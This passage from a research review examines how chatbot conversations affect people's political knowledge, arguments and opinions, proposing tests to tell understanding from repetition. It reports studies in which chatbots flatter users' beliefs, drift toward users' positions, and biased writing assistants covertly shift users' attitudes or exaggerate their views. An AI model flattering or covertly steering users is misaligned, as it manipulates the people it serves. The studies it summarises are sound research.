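Researchers who relied on Ruth's own ratings would recommend the wrong conversation.

Self-reported learning is a poor substitute for a test because Ruth has to compare what she knows now with her memory of what she knew before, and she may overstate how much she learned because she enjoyed the chat. It still has some use, since a ten-question test misses most of what a person could learn. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that self-reported learning predicted changes in attitude but not in action.

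Researchers can compare confidence with knowledge directly by asking how sure people are of each answer:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers that are right

If Ruth is 80% sure of her answers on average and gets 50% of them right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers can't calculate this from a single rating of how well she understands the issue, because nobody knows what test score a rating of 6 out of 7 should correspond to.

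### Chatbots against search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested 1,147 UK residents. Participants first rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. One true statement was that a prison place costs roughly as much as a place at Eton College, an expensive private school. One false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

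The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine to research two of the four topics. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

The study measured knowledge as the gap between people's agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones. On the seven-point scale, this gap grew by roughly 0.4 points more on topics people researched than on the others (0.26 in the units of the study's statistical model, where the average gap of 0.67 corresponded to about one point). That is a modest gain for 18 to 20 minutes of research.

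The gains from chatbots and from search differed by 0.02. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the margin of error on this difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Search could have been better by about a third of the average gain, or chatbots by about half of it. The result is good evidence that people learned something from chatbots, with no sign that they learned less than from search. It doesn't establish that the two are equally effective, though the paper's title suggests they are.

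In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to flatter participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. But the researchers had also told the arguing version to use only accurate information, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that is willing to mislead.

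Agreement ratings have weaknesses as a test of knowledge. Someone who takes the chatbot's word for a fact improves her score as much as someone who checks it. The researchers also chose the false statements beforehand, so the test would usually miss any new falsehood that a chatbot made up and a participant believed. And not every statement was clearly true or false. The researchers counted it as true that the Arctic is "expected to become ice-free by 2030", although scientists disagree about the date. A participant who discovered this disagreement and became less sure would have lost marks.

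In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion from two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users learned about as much and were about as confident.

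### Applying the facts

A much smaller study suggests that the type of test matters. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (*Learning by Chatting?*, 2026) asked people to learn about nutrition for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries switched off. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 and the Google group 12.86. If people learned equally well with both tools, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

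The gaps were larger on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. On the first, which involved interpreting a nutrition label, correct answers rose from 13 to 20 out of 21 in the Google group but fell from 9 to 8 out of 14 in the ChatGPT group. On the second, which involved comparing animal and plant sources of protein, 57% of the Google group answered correctly, compared with 21% of the ChatGPT group.

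Participants' diaries suggest a reason. ChatGPT often gave people a finished product, such as a meal plan or grocery list, even when they had asked about general principles. People took away such a product in 47% of the ChatGPT group's diary entries, compared with 6% of the Google group's. ChatGPT users may therefore have got a good plan for the week without learning how to make one.

The researchers chose these two questions after comparing the groups on all nine multiple-choice questions, so chance could have contributed to the gaps. More seriously, 26 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 19 of the 40 assigned to Google did not complete the study, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The result is worth following up but is weak evidence by itself.

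People described ending their search satisfied in 88% of the ChatGPT entries and 89% of the Google ones, so whatever the ChatGPT group failed to learn about nutrition labels did not show up as noticeably lower satisfaction.

### Why explanations can raise confidence without knowledge

Confidence and knowledge also diverged in *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026). The researchers analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot tutor. Participants took a test and rated their confidence in their understanding before and after. The tutor explained ideas from a set of news articles and asked open questions, but it had instructions not to give away the test answers.

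When the tutor devoted more of its replies to explanation, participants' confidence rose more, but their knowledge rose, if anything, less, although that overall association could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that explanations help people learn by getting them to think harder. However, the indirect effect they report is negative, which, taken at face value, means that more explanation went with smaller gains in knowledge.

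Longer conversations were linked to larger gains in knowledge only among people who felt capable of understanding politics and those who used many words associated with insight, such as "realize" and "understand". Counting words is a crude way to measure insight, because it may also count "I don't understand" as a sign of insight.

These are only associations, because the researchers didn't randomize the amount of explanation. Participants who were struggling may have prompted the tutor to give longer explanations and also learned less. That would explain the pattern in knowledge, though it is less clear why struggling participants would become more confident.

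In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how these worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices showed people what they didn't know. The illusion was much weaker for simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, since people can tell quickly whether they know a name.

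Researchers can use the same procedure after a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose Ruth rates her understanding of ranked-choice voting at 6 out of 7, and they ask her to describe the count from the first ballot to the winner. She writes that votes move to people's second choices, but realises she can't say whose votes move or when the process stops, so she lowers her rating to 3. Researchers would not have found this gap by counting her reasons.

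A chatbot could plausibly strengthen the illusion because its explanations are usually clear, and people may mistake following an explanation for being able to give one. Furniturewala and colleagues' results fit this idea but don't test it. An experiment could test it by asking a random half of each group, chatbot and control, to explain the mechanism before rating their understanding. If the chatbot inflates people's sense of understanding, having to explain should lower the ratings more in the chatbot group.

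### When researchers only ask

Many studies don't test knowledge. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave 331 people in Germany a chatbot to help them prepare for the 2024 European Parliament election. It answered their questions, asked for their views on a series of policies, and compared them with the parties' positions. Participants typically spent about ten minutes with it. They then rated how much their understanding had improved. The median rating was 5 out of 7, and the middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 6.

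This shows that people found the chatbot informative, but it is weak evidence that they learned the parties' positions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o without a database of party documents, so some of its answers could have been wrong, and a user who believed a mistake would have felt just as well informed. People who liked AI or used it often reported larger gains. They may have been better at getting useful answers, or more inclined to think well of the answers they got.

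*The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies. In all four, using language models was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement. But *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study of undergraduates in which using ChatGPT raised self-reported engagement and lowered test results, compared with a control group that studied in traditional ways. Students may well learn from AI on average, but the second study shows why their own reports are a poor way to tell when they have.

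People's reports about their own opinions raise a similar problem. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Talk2AI data from 770 Italian adults, who each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Most who started out highly convinced stayed that way, yet many participants reported a fair amount of opinion change, with ratings between 60 and 90 out of 100 especially common.

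Both answers could be sincere. Someone who learns that climate change affects crop prices may say that the conversation changed her views, even though she is just as convinced as before that governments should act. She would be answering a question about opinion by reporting that she had learned something. Or she may have wanted to be polite about the chatbot. People who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, which fits either explanation.

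The study can't separate these possibilities, because it had no control group and none of its feedback measures tested factual knowledge. The researchers also didn't measure conviction until after the first conversation. If that conversation weakened people's convictions and the next three didn't, the ratings would look stable. The participants were also unusually persistent, since only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations.

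### What people can do with what they learned

Researchers can ask people to use what they have learned instead of quizzing them. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. Participants learned about a practical topic from AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice about it.

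*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few studies. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, then researched the topic using either ChatGPT or Google. In another, 1,979 people got the same information as either a set of linked websites or a single summary, which rules out the possibility that one group had found better material. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, so that everyone used the same company's product.

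People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and writing advice, and their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person. In a further experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from rated the summary group's advice as less helpful and less informative (Price, 2025, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*). Adding web links to the summaries didn't solve the problem. Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that people who had read a summary weren't motivated to look into the original sources.

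In these experiments, people who used AI also reported learning less, which suggests that AI doesn't always inflate people's sense of what they know. They may have judged their learning by how little effort they had made.

Melumad and Yun interpret the results as showing that summaries produce shallower knowledge. That is plausible, but advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. The summary group felt less ownership of their advice and put less thought into it, so some of them may have known more than they wrote down, particularly as their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. Original advice is also not necessarily better. If the best advice is to water tomatoes regularly, everyone should say so. The readers' ratings are more convincing than the measures of length or originality, though readers can give high ratings to advice that is detailed but wrong.

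For opinions, the more troubling finding is perhaps that summaries make people's advice more alike, since people who read similar summaries of a political issue may also give similar reasons for their views.

### From facts to opinions

As in a deliberative poll, a change of opinion is more likely to have come from careful thought if tested knowledge also rose. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, researching a topic increased people's knowledge of it and made them agree more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones. The shift in opinion was about the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This is consistent with the facts having changed their minds, but participants could also have absorbed the outlook of their sources along with the facts. The researchers analysed facts and opinions separately, so their results don't show whether the people who learned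 most also changed their opinions most.

People can also learn facts without changing their view. Zhu and colleagues found that their chatbot encouraged both reflection and rationalisation without necessarily altering opinions. If Ruth learns that ranked ballots take longer to count and stays at 40, she may have weighed the delay and decided that it didn't matter much. In that case her opinion is more considered than before, but a study that measures only changes in opinion would record no effect.

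The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that a ranked-choice winner always has the support of most people who voted. This is false, because some ballots drop out before the last round. Ruth thinks that winners should have majority support, so she reasons correctly from what she was told and moves to 60. She understands her reason for changing her mind, but it rests on a false claim. Her score on a standard quiz may even improve if she also learned some true facts and none of the questions covers the false claim.

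To catch such cases, researchers would have to check the transcripts for false claims and ask each participant about the ones she heard. They could then correct the errors and ask for her opinion again, much as researchers did when debriefing people in the study of conspiracy promotion. If Ruth goes back to 40, her new opinion depended on the false claim. If she stays at 60, either she has other reasons or the correction didn't persuade her, and they would have to ask her which.

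## How can repeating an AI's argument be told from understanding it?

After her chat with the AI, Ruth can say that ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted. Her count of reasons goes up by one whether she has worked out why this is true or only remembers reading it on the screen.

The number of points people list about an issue can rise a lot with little effort. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) describes people who watched AI-generated debates in the form of Japanese rap battles. The viewers listed 254 opinions and discussion points beforehand and 247 new ones afterwards. They didn't have to argue with anyone, so the new points may show only what they had noticed.

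Chatbots make reasons especially easy to collect because they answer in full paragraphs. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) points out that this may spare students the work of combining information from different places. Researchers also tend to ask for reasons within minutes of the conversation, when Ruth still remembers its phrasing. In an online survey, she could paste in a sentence from the chat or have another chatbot write her answer. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) notes that researchers can no longer assume a person wrote a given text. They can block pasting, time the typing, or ask for spoken answers, but a determined participant can still retype a chatbot's answer or read it aloud.

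There is no standard test for telling repetition from understanding, and no published study seems to have measured argument repertoire before and after conversations with an AI. The seven tests below are therefore a proposal, drawn from existing methods that researchers don't seem to have tried together. Three are based on what Ruth wrote, and four require her to do something with the argument.

### Shared words

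The simplest test checks how many of Ruth's phrases also occur in the chatbot's messages. Researchers can take every run of three consecutive words in her answer and calculate:

overlap = three-word runs that also occur in the chatbot's messages ÷ all three-word runs in the answer

Suppose the chatbot wrote, "Ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted on candidates who can't win." Ruth might give any of these answers (counting "ranked-choice" as one word):

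| Ruth's answer | Shared runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted." | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| "Ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted, but only if you rank enough candidates." | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| "My ballot still counts if my favorite gets knocked out." | 0 of 8 | 0% |

Ruth's second answer arguably shows the most understanding because she added a condition, but it received only the middle score. The third answer could be her own thought or a paraphrase of something else in the chat.

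Researchers who rely on overlap in wording will sometimes misjudge whether Ruth understood the argument. High overlap suggests that she took her wording from the chatbot, but she may still have understood it, since people learn a subject partly by learning its phrases. Finding other words usually takes some grasp of the meaning, but overlap can also be low because she swapped in a few synonyms without following the argument.

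### Who borrowed from whom?

A measure of overlap also has to track who used a phrase first, because chatbots repeat their users' words. Suppose Ruth mentioned "spoiler candidates" in her first message and the chatbot repeated the phrase. If she used it again in the survey, a simple overlap score would count her own phrase as borrowed from the chatbot.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured borrowing in each direction in real conversations with ChatGPT. For any one word, the score is:

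borrowing = chance that a reply contains the word when the previous message did − chance that any reply contains it

Suppose Ruth uses "spoiler" in 10% of all her replies, but in 30% of her replies to messages that contain it. Her score is 0.2. If the chatbot uses the word in 20% of all its replies and 60% of its replies to her messages that contain it, its score is 0.4.

For common nouns in English conversations, ChatGPT scored 0.442 on average and its users scored 0.141. People talking with other people scored between 0.103 and 0.132, so users seem to borrow from ChatGPT about as much as they would from a person. ChatGPT seems to borrow about three times as much from its users as they borrow from it. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages studied. These conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently. Part of each score probably reflects the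 topic, because two people discussing dogs will both write "dog" without copying each other.

Chatbots also move towards their users' positions. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people in the United States to consider everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated with GPT-4o, which started on the side opposite the participant's. A control group read a statement of the opposing view instead. The researchers then gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its agreement with the proposal.

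The model's position moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, or by 1.48 when it had personal information about the participant. Participants' ratings moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points in these two groups, hardly more than the 0.75 in the control group. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

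Jiang and colleagues compared people who debated with a control group that had also read an opposing case, so their results show only that debating added little to reading. Their conclusion that human opinions barely shifted is therefore too strong. Their averages also count a move in either direction as a change, so they can't show how many points people moved towards the model.

The study does show why a match between Ruth's final answer and the chatbot's last message is poor evidence that she learned from it. Researchers should count a phrase or reason as borrowed only if the chatbot used it before Ruth did, counting her opening answer as well as her messages. They can also compare her final answer with other people's chats on the same topic. If it resembles those as closely as it resembles her own chat, the resemblance probably comes from the topic.

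### Words that spread without changing anyone's mind

Ruth may pick up some of a chatbot's vocabulary before she joins the study. Anderson and colleagues analysed 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after it. Use of twenty words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "align", rose by about 23% on a weighted average, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. Fourteen of the twenty became more common, five of them by more than chance could plausibly explain, but "crucial" and "realm" became rarer.

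A similar shift has appeared in writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that words overused by AI became on average 15.1% more common in news articles, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. AI may have written some of those articles, so the podcasts are better evidence that people now choose these words more often. Nobody knows whether they picked them up from AI.

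Someone can start saying "align" without changing any opinion, so this shows unusually clearly what a pure wording change would look like. It also means Ruth's answer could sound like a chatbot's even if she had spent the ten minutes discussing gardening. Researchers should therefore ask the control group to write reasons too, and measure how much AI-sounding language those reasons contain.

### The same reason in different words

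Researchers can catch paraphrases by comparing meanings instead of words. A common method uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the closest match.

The method can fail badly on single words. Juzek found that the English verb "emphasize" scored only 0.47 with its direct Dutch translation, *beklemtonen*, but 0.65 with *afwerken*, which means "to finish". The method should work better on whole sentences in one language, since they give the model more context, but it may still rate "this stops votes being wasted" as very similar to "this doesn't stop votes being wasted".

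It is probably safer to judge directly whether two arguments are the same. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label pairs of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Its labels matched one human annotator's on only 69% of the pairs and another's on only 63%. But when the researchers reduced the four labels to two, substantial overlap or not, the model agreed with both annotators on 93%. A model can therefore help decide whether Ruth's reason is one the chatbot gave, but it is less reliable for judging how close the two are.

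If Ruth's reason matches one of the chatbot's, she has probably remembered the point at least roughly. A reason that doesn't match may be her own or a garbled version of the chatbot's. The likely mistake is to credit the chatbot with a reason she would have thought of anyway. *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018) describes a chatbot built to collect arguments from people. Many of them gave the same argument in different words, so people can evidently arrive at the same argument without copying each other.

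### Reasons she didn't give before

Researchers can also count only the reasons that are new. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) did this in *Search or Chat?*, the closest existing study to a test of argument repertoire after AI conversations. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a statement, such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms", then research the topic with either a chatbot or a search engine and list arguments again.

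Chatbot users gave 2.77 new arguments on average and search users gave 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of each group reported the same attitude as before, so many people probably gained arguments without changing their view.

The researchers had planned to subtract the first count of arguments from the second, but they dropped this plan because most participants didn't repeat arguments they had already given. The same problem would affect Ruth's score. If she leaves out her old objection that ranking gives some people two votes, she may have given it up, or she may not have felt like typing it again. Researchers could avoid this by showing people their earlier reasons and asking which ones they still accept. This would also help identify narrow concessions.

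New arguments don't always come from the conversation. Everyone in the study used one of the two tools, so the study can't show how many new arguments people would have given if the researchers had asked them twice without a tool.

If Ruth gives a relevant reason that appears in neither her first answer nor the transcript, that is some evidence that she has thought for herself, though she may have had the reason all along and not mentioned it. If she doesn't, that shows very little, because she may have been satisfied with the chatbot's reasons.

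Original reasons may become less common if more people rely on chatbots for arguments. Kim and colleagues compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but no longer anxiously pursuing sterility. Human writers also raised advertising, cultural differences and religious purification. Even when the researchers asked for varied essays, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments.

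This comparison probably exaggerates how varied ordinary people's arguments are, because the newspaper invited its contributors and presumably wanted different views. But it still suggests that thousands of participants who talk with chatbots could end up with much the same reasons.

A bot can also broaden a discussion if it is designed to. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments in which groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot checked the conversation against a list of arguments at three points and each time raised one that nobody had mentioned. Groups without the bot averaged 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. Groups with it averaged 16.2 to 17.4, about 5–13% more.

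However, the researchers counted an argument if participants either introduced it or responded to it. The bot raised three arguments per discussion, and the average increase was at most two, so replies to the bot could account for all of it. Participants at least engaged with more arguments, but the count doesn't show how well they understood them.

### Asking Ruth to use the argument

The remaining tests are harder to pass by remembering a sentence:

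| Test | Question | If she can only repeat | If she understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed explanation | Two weeks later, without the transcript: how do ranked ballots stop votes being wasted? | "They make every vote count." | "If my candidate is dropped, my ballot passes to my next choice." |
| Other side's best case | What is the strongest case for the present system? | "People don't like change." | "Anyone can follow the count, and we get a quick result." |
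| Fresh objection | People can already avoid wasting their votes by picking a front-runner. Is that a good enough answer? | "No, because ranked ballots stop votes being wasted." | "No, because then they can't show who they really want." |
| Transfer question | A club is choosing between two trips. Would ranked ballots stop votes being wasted? | "Yes, every vote would count." | "No, there isn't a third trip whose votes could move." |

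Asking Ruth for an explanation two weeks later keeps her from relying on exact wording she has just read. If she can still explain how the votes move, she probably understood the argument. If not, she may have understood it at the time and forgotten, so researchers should also ask the same question straight after the chat. A likely mistake is accepting a slogan as an explanation, since people can easily remember a slogan for two weeks.

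Researchers can ask Ruth to state the other side's best case to see whether she knows what she is rejecting. They could then ask supporters of the present system whether they would accept her version. A weak answer may only mean that the chatbot never told her the other side. If she has switched sides, she can pass by repeating her old objections, so researchers should ask for the best case on both sides. They are likely to mistake a good answer for proof that she is open-minded.

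Arguing for a side can also change people's opinions. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot, in two sessions 14 days apart. Those who defended their own view against a chatbot initially moved further towards the other side than those who argued against their own view.

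Over the following two weeks, people who had argued against their own view with a chatbot reported a small increase in their general tendency to take other people's perspectives. This result is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance and the comparison group without AI had only ten people. But the experiment is a good reason to record Ruth's final rating before asking her to argue for either side, since arguing could change the opinion researchers are trying to measure.

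Researchers can test a participant's understanding with a new objection that the transcript of her conversation with the AI doesn't answer. She passes if her reply addresses the objection or concedes it for a good reason. She fails if she only restates her claim, but she may also fail because she is tired or types slowly. When scoring replies, researchers are likely to err by mistaking stubbornness for understanding.

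*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that essays by language models can score at least as high as students' essays. A good essay is therefore weak evidence of what a student has learned, and the paper suggests adding a graded section in which students justify parts of their argument.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, came close to running an objection test. They had 83 students prepare for a discussion about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student first talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave both sides. The students then chatted with a research assistant who raised prepared counterarguments.

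After the chatbot conversation, 59% of students whose chatbot disagreed with them had changed their stated position, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot agreed and 31% of those who heard both sides. Only the difference between 59% and 31% was statistically significant.

The chatbots may also have affected how students talked to the assistant. Students used agreeing phrases in 49% of the analysed exchanges after talking to an agreeable chatbot, 39% after a balanced one and 31% after one that disagreed. Those who had just spent several rounds with an agreeable chatbot may have carried its manner into the next conversation. The 502 exchanges came from only 83 people, which makes the pattern less certain. The researchers also coded whether students expressed agreement, but not whether their replies answered the counterarguments. Coding for that would make the same design a test of understanding.

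In a larger study, a chatbot could put the objections to participants. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes chatbots that ask users for their reasons and challenge them. For a fair test, the chatbot would have to give everyone the same objections and avoid hinting at the answers.

The transfer question is probably the hardest to answer by repeating the chatbot's argument, provided the chatbot never discussed the same case. A more demanding version might describe a club of 20 people choosing a trip. Eight vote for the museum, seven for the beach and five for the lake, and all five lake supporters prefer the beach to the museum. The museum wins if each person has one vote. With ranked ballots, the lake drops out and the beach wins by 12 to 8. If Ruth understands the argument, she should be able to say who wins under each system and explain that, under the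 first, the five lake supporters could not express their preference for the beach over the museum.

A participant who answers this question correctly can apply the argument, though she may still not agree with it. A wrong answer may mean that she didn't understand the argument or that she misread the numbers. The likely mistake is to credit the chatbot with an ability she already had, so researchers should ask a similar question before the conversation and give both questions to a control group. The nutrition study in which people had to interpret a food label used this general kind of question, but no experiment on AI and political opinion seems to have done so.

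### Who should score the answers?

These tests produce a lot of text, which a language model can score cheaply. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, GPT-5 mini counted the new arguments. A researcher who recounted 20 responses got nearly the same results, with an agreement score of 0.91 out of 1. But 20 responses is a small sample, and counting arguments is easier than judging whether someone understands them.

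The main danger is that the grading model will reward fluent writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Its marks for style and language were similar to the human examiners', but it gave higher marks overall and largely missed the legal and logical weaknesses they had found.

Other research has found related biases. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that AI judges may favor answers that are long, detailed or full of references to authorities. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges on average favored longer answers more than humans did, although two small models favored them slightly less. When comparing two answers, the judges also tended to prefer the first. Kim and colleagues found that models built to predict human preferences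 favored common arguments and AI-written essays.

Such a judge might well give Ruth a higher score for copying one of the chatbot's polished paragraphs than for writing "if mine goes out it jumps to my second pick", even though the clumsy sentence is better evidence that she understands.

Researchers need people to score at least a sample of the answers without knowing where they came from. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is a good model, because its human raters didn't know which AI a participant had used, what the researchers had told the participant about it, or what score an AI judge had given. The AI judge agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, so automated scoring can work.

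Raters shouldn't know whether Ruth wrote an answer before or after the conversation, or whether she was in the control group. Researchers should mix the answers together and remove giveaways such as "the AI told me". The people who judge her understanding shouldn't see the transcript either, so a different team should check her answers for wording borrowed from the AI.

If the researchers then use a model to score the remaining answers, they should compare its scores with the human ones separately for the chatbot group and the control group. Even if the scores agree well overall, the model may overrate polished writing. If people who have talked with a chatbot write more polished answers, that bias will look like an effect of the conversation.

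## When AI helps write an opinion, does the writer's view change?

Suppose Ruth, who now rates ranked-choice voting at 60, asks a chatbot to write her a paragraph for a neighborhood website. It writes that ranked-choice voting is "an essential reform that gives every citizen a real voice". She thinks this sounds better than anything she would have written, so she posts it unchanged. Her neighbors will take her for a firm supporter, as would a researcher who judged her opinion from the post, although she would still rate ranked-choice voting at 60.

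Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how far AI-written text misrepresents people. Across their experiments, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about political proposals, and 11,091 others rated the paragraphs. The main experiment had 1,501 of the writers and 10,017 of the readers, and worked as follows:

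1. Writers rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT received the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own version.
3. Writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain their view.
4. Readers rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities, without knowing that AI had written any of them.

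Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and their edits were usually small. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of these they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph by then, so they weren't just saving themselves work.

The AI's paragraphs made writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8. These figures leave out cases where writers preferred their own version, so they cover text that people might have used.

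The researchers tested whether the AI was only putting into words what people had expressed badly. They asked writers about themselves, including how confident they were, and compared the answers with readers' impressions of them. Readers judged writers less accurately from the AI's text than from the writers' own, so many people had apparently approved a paragraph that misrepresented them.

AI also made writers seem more similar in confidence. Those who had seemed unsure in their own words seemed about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who had already seemed sure gained about 3. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this difference, but not why confidence ratings also varied less overall for the AI's paragraphs.

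### Warnings and other remedies

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, so in a second experiment, the researchers warned some of the 669 writers that it tends to do this. The warning had no detectable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. Having the model write several drafts, then using the one that another model predicted would seem closest to the writer's own position, cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's version 49% of the time, down from 59%. People like to seem confident and clear, and the selected drafts made writers seem less so than the usual AI text did.

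The stronger wording can also influence other people. When the researchers showed some of the paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted ones moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs where AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed that impression least. So a paragraph that overstates Ruth's view could change her neighbors' views without changing hers.

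Text alone is therefore a poor measure of what its writer believes. If researchers judged people's opinions from what they wrote after a conversation, those who had used AI to write it would look more convinced even if they weren't. The added extremity of 4.5 points is about half the average shift in ratings from a whole conversation in the UK persuasion study.

Röttger and colleagues don't report whether they asked writers to rate the proposals again after approving the AI's paragraph. Some writers may have come to agree with the stronger wording.

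### Biased suggestions and later answers

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether help with wording can change a writer's opinion. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

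People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side when they wrote. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19. These effects are about as large as those of a typical message designed to persuade, but less than half the effect on people's writing, which was about 0.5.

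The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before the writing task, because they didn't want anyone to feel bound by an earlier answer. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the groups, but it can't show which people changed. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had believed beforehand, and the assistants seem to have slightly shifted these recollections too. Some people may have changed their view and then remembered the new view as one they had always held.

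GPT-3 is an old model, and the study covered one topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second saw pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, and could press a key to accept them. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

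People who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. This is as large as the effect of many persuasive conversations. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, though comparing them with the control group isn't quite fair because they weren't a random subset. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position, which would make it less likely that their initial views explain the shift.

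Suggestions also had more effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the AI's views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from when each group saw the arguments. People saw the list before the essay and could forget it as they wrote, while the suggestions kept appearing throughout the writing, when people were looking for something to say.

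### Why warnings might fail

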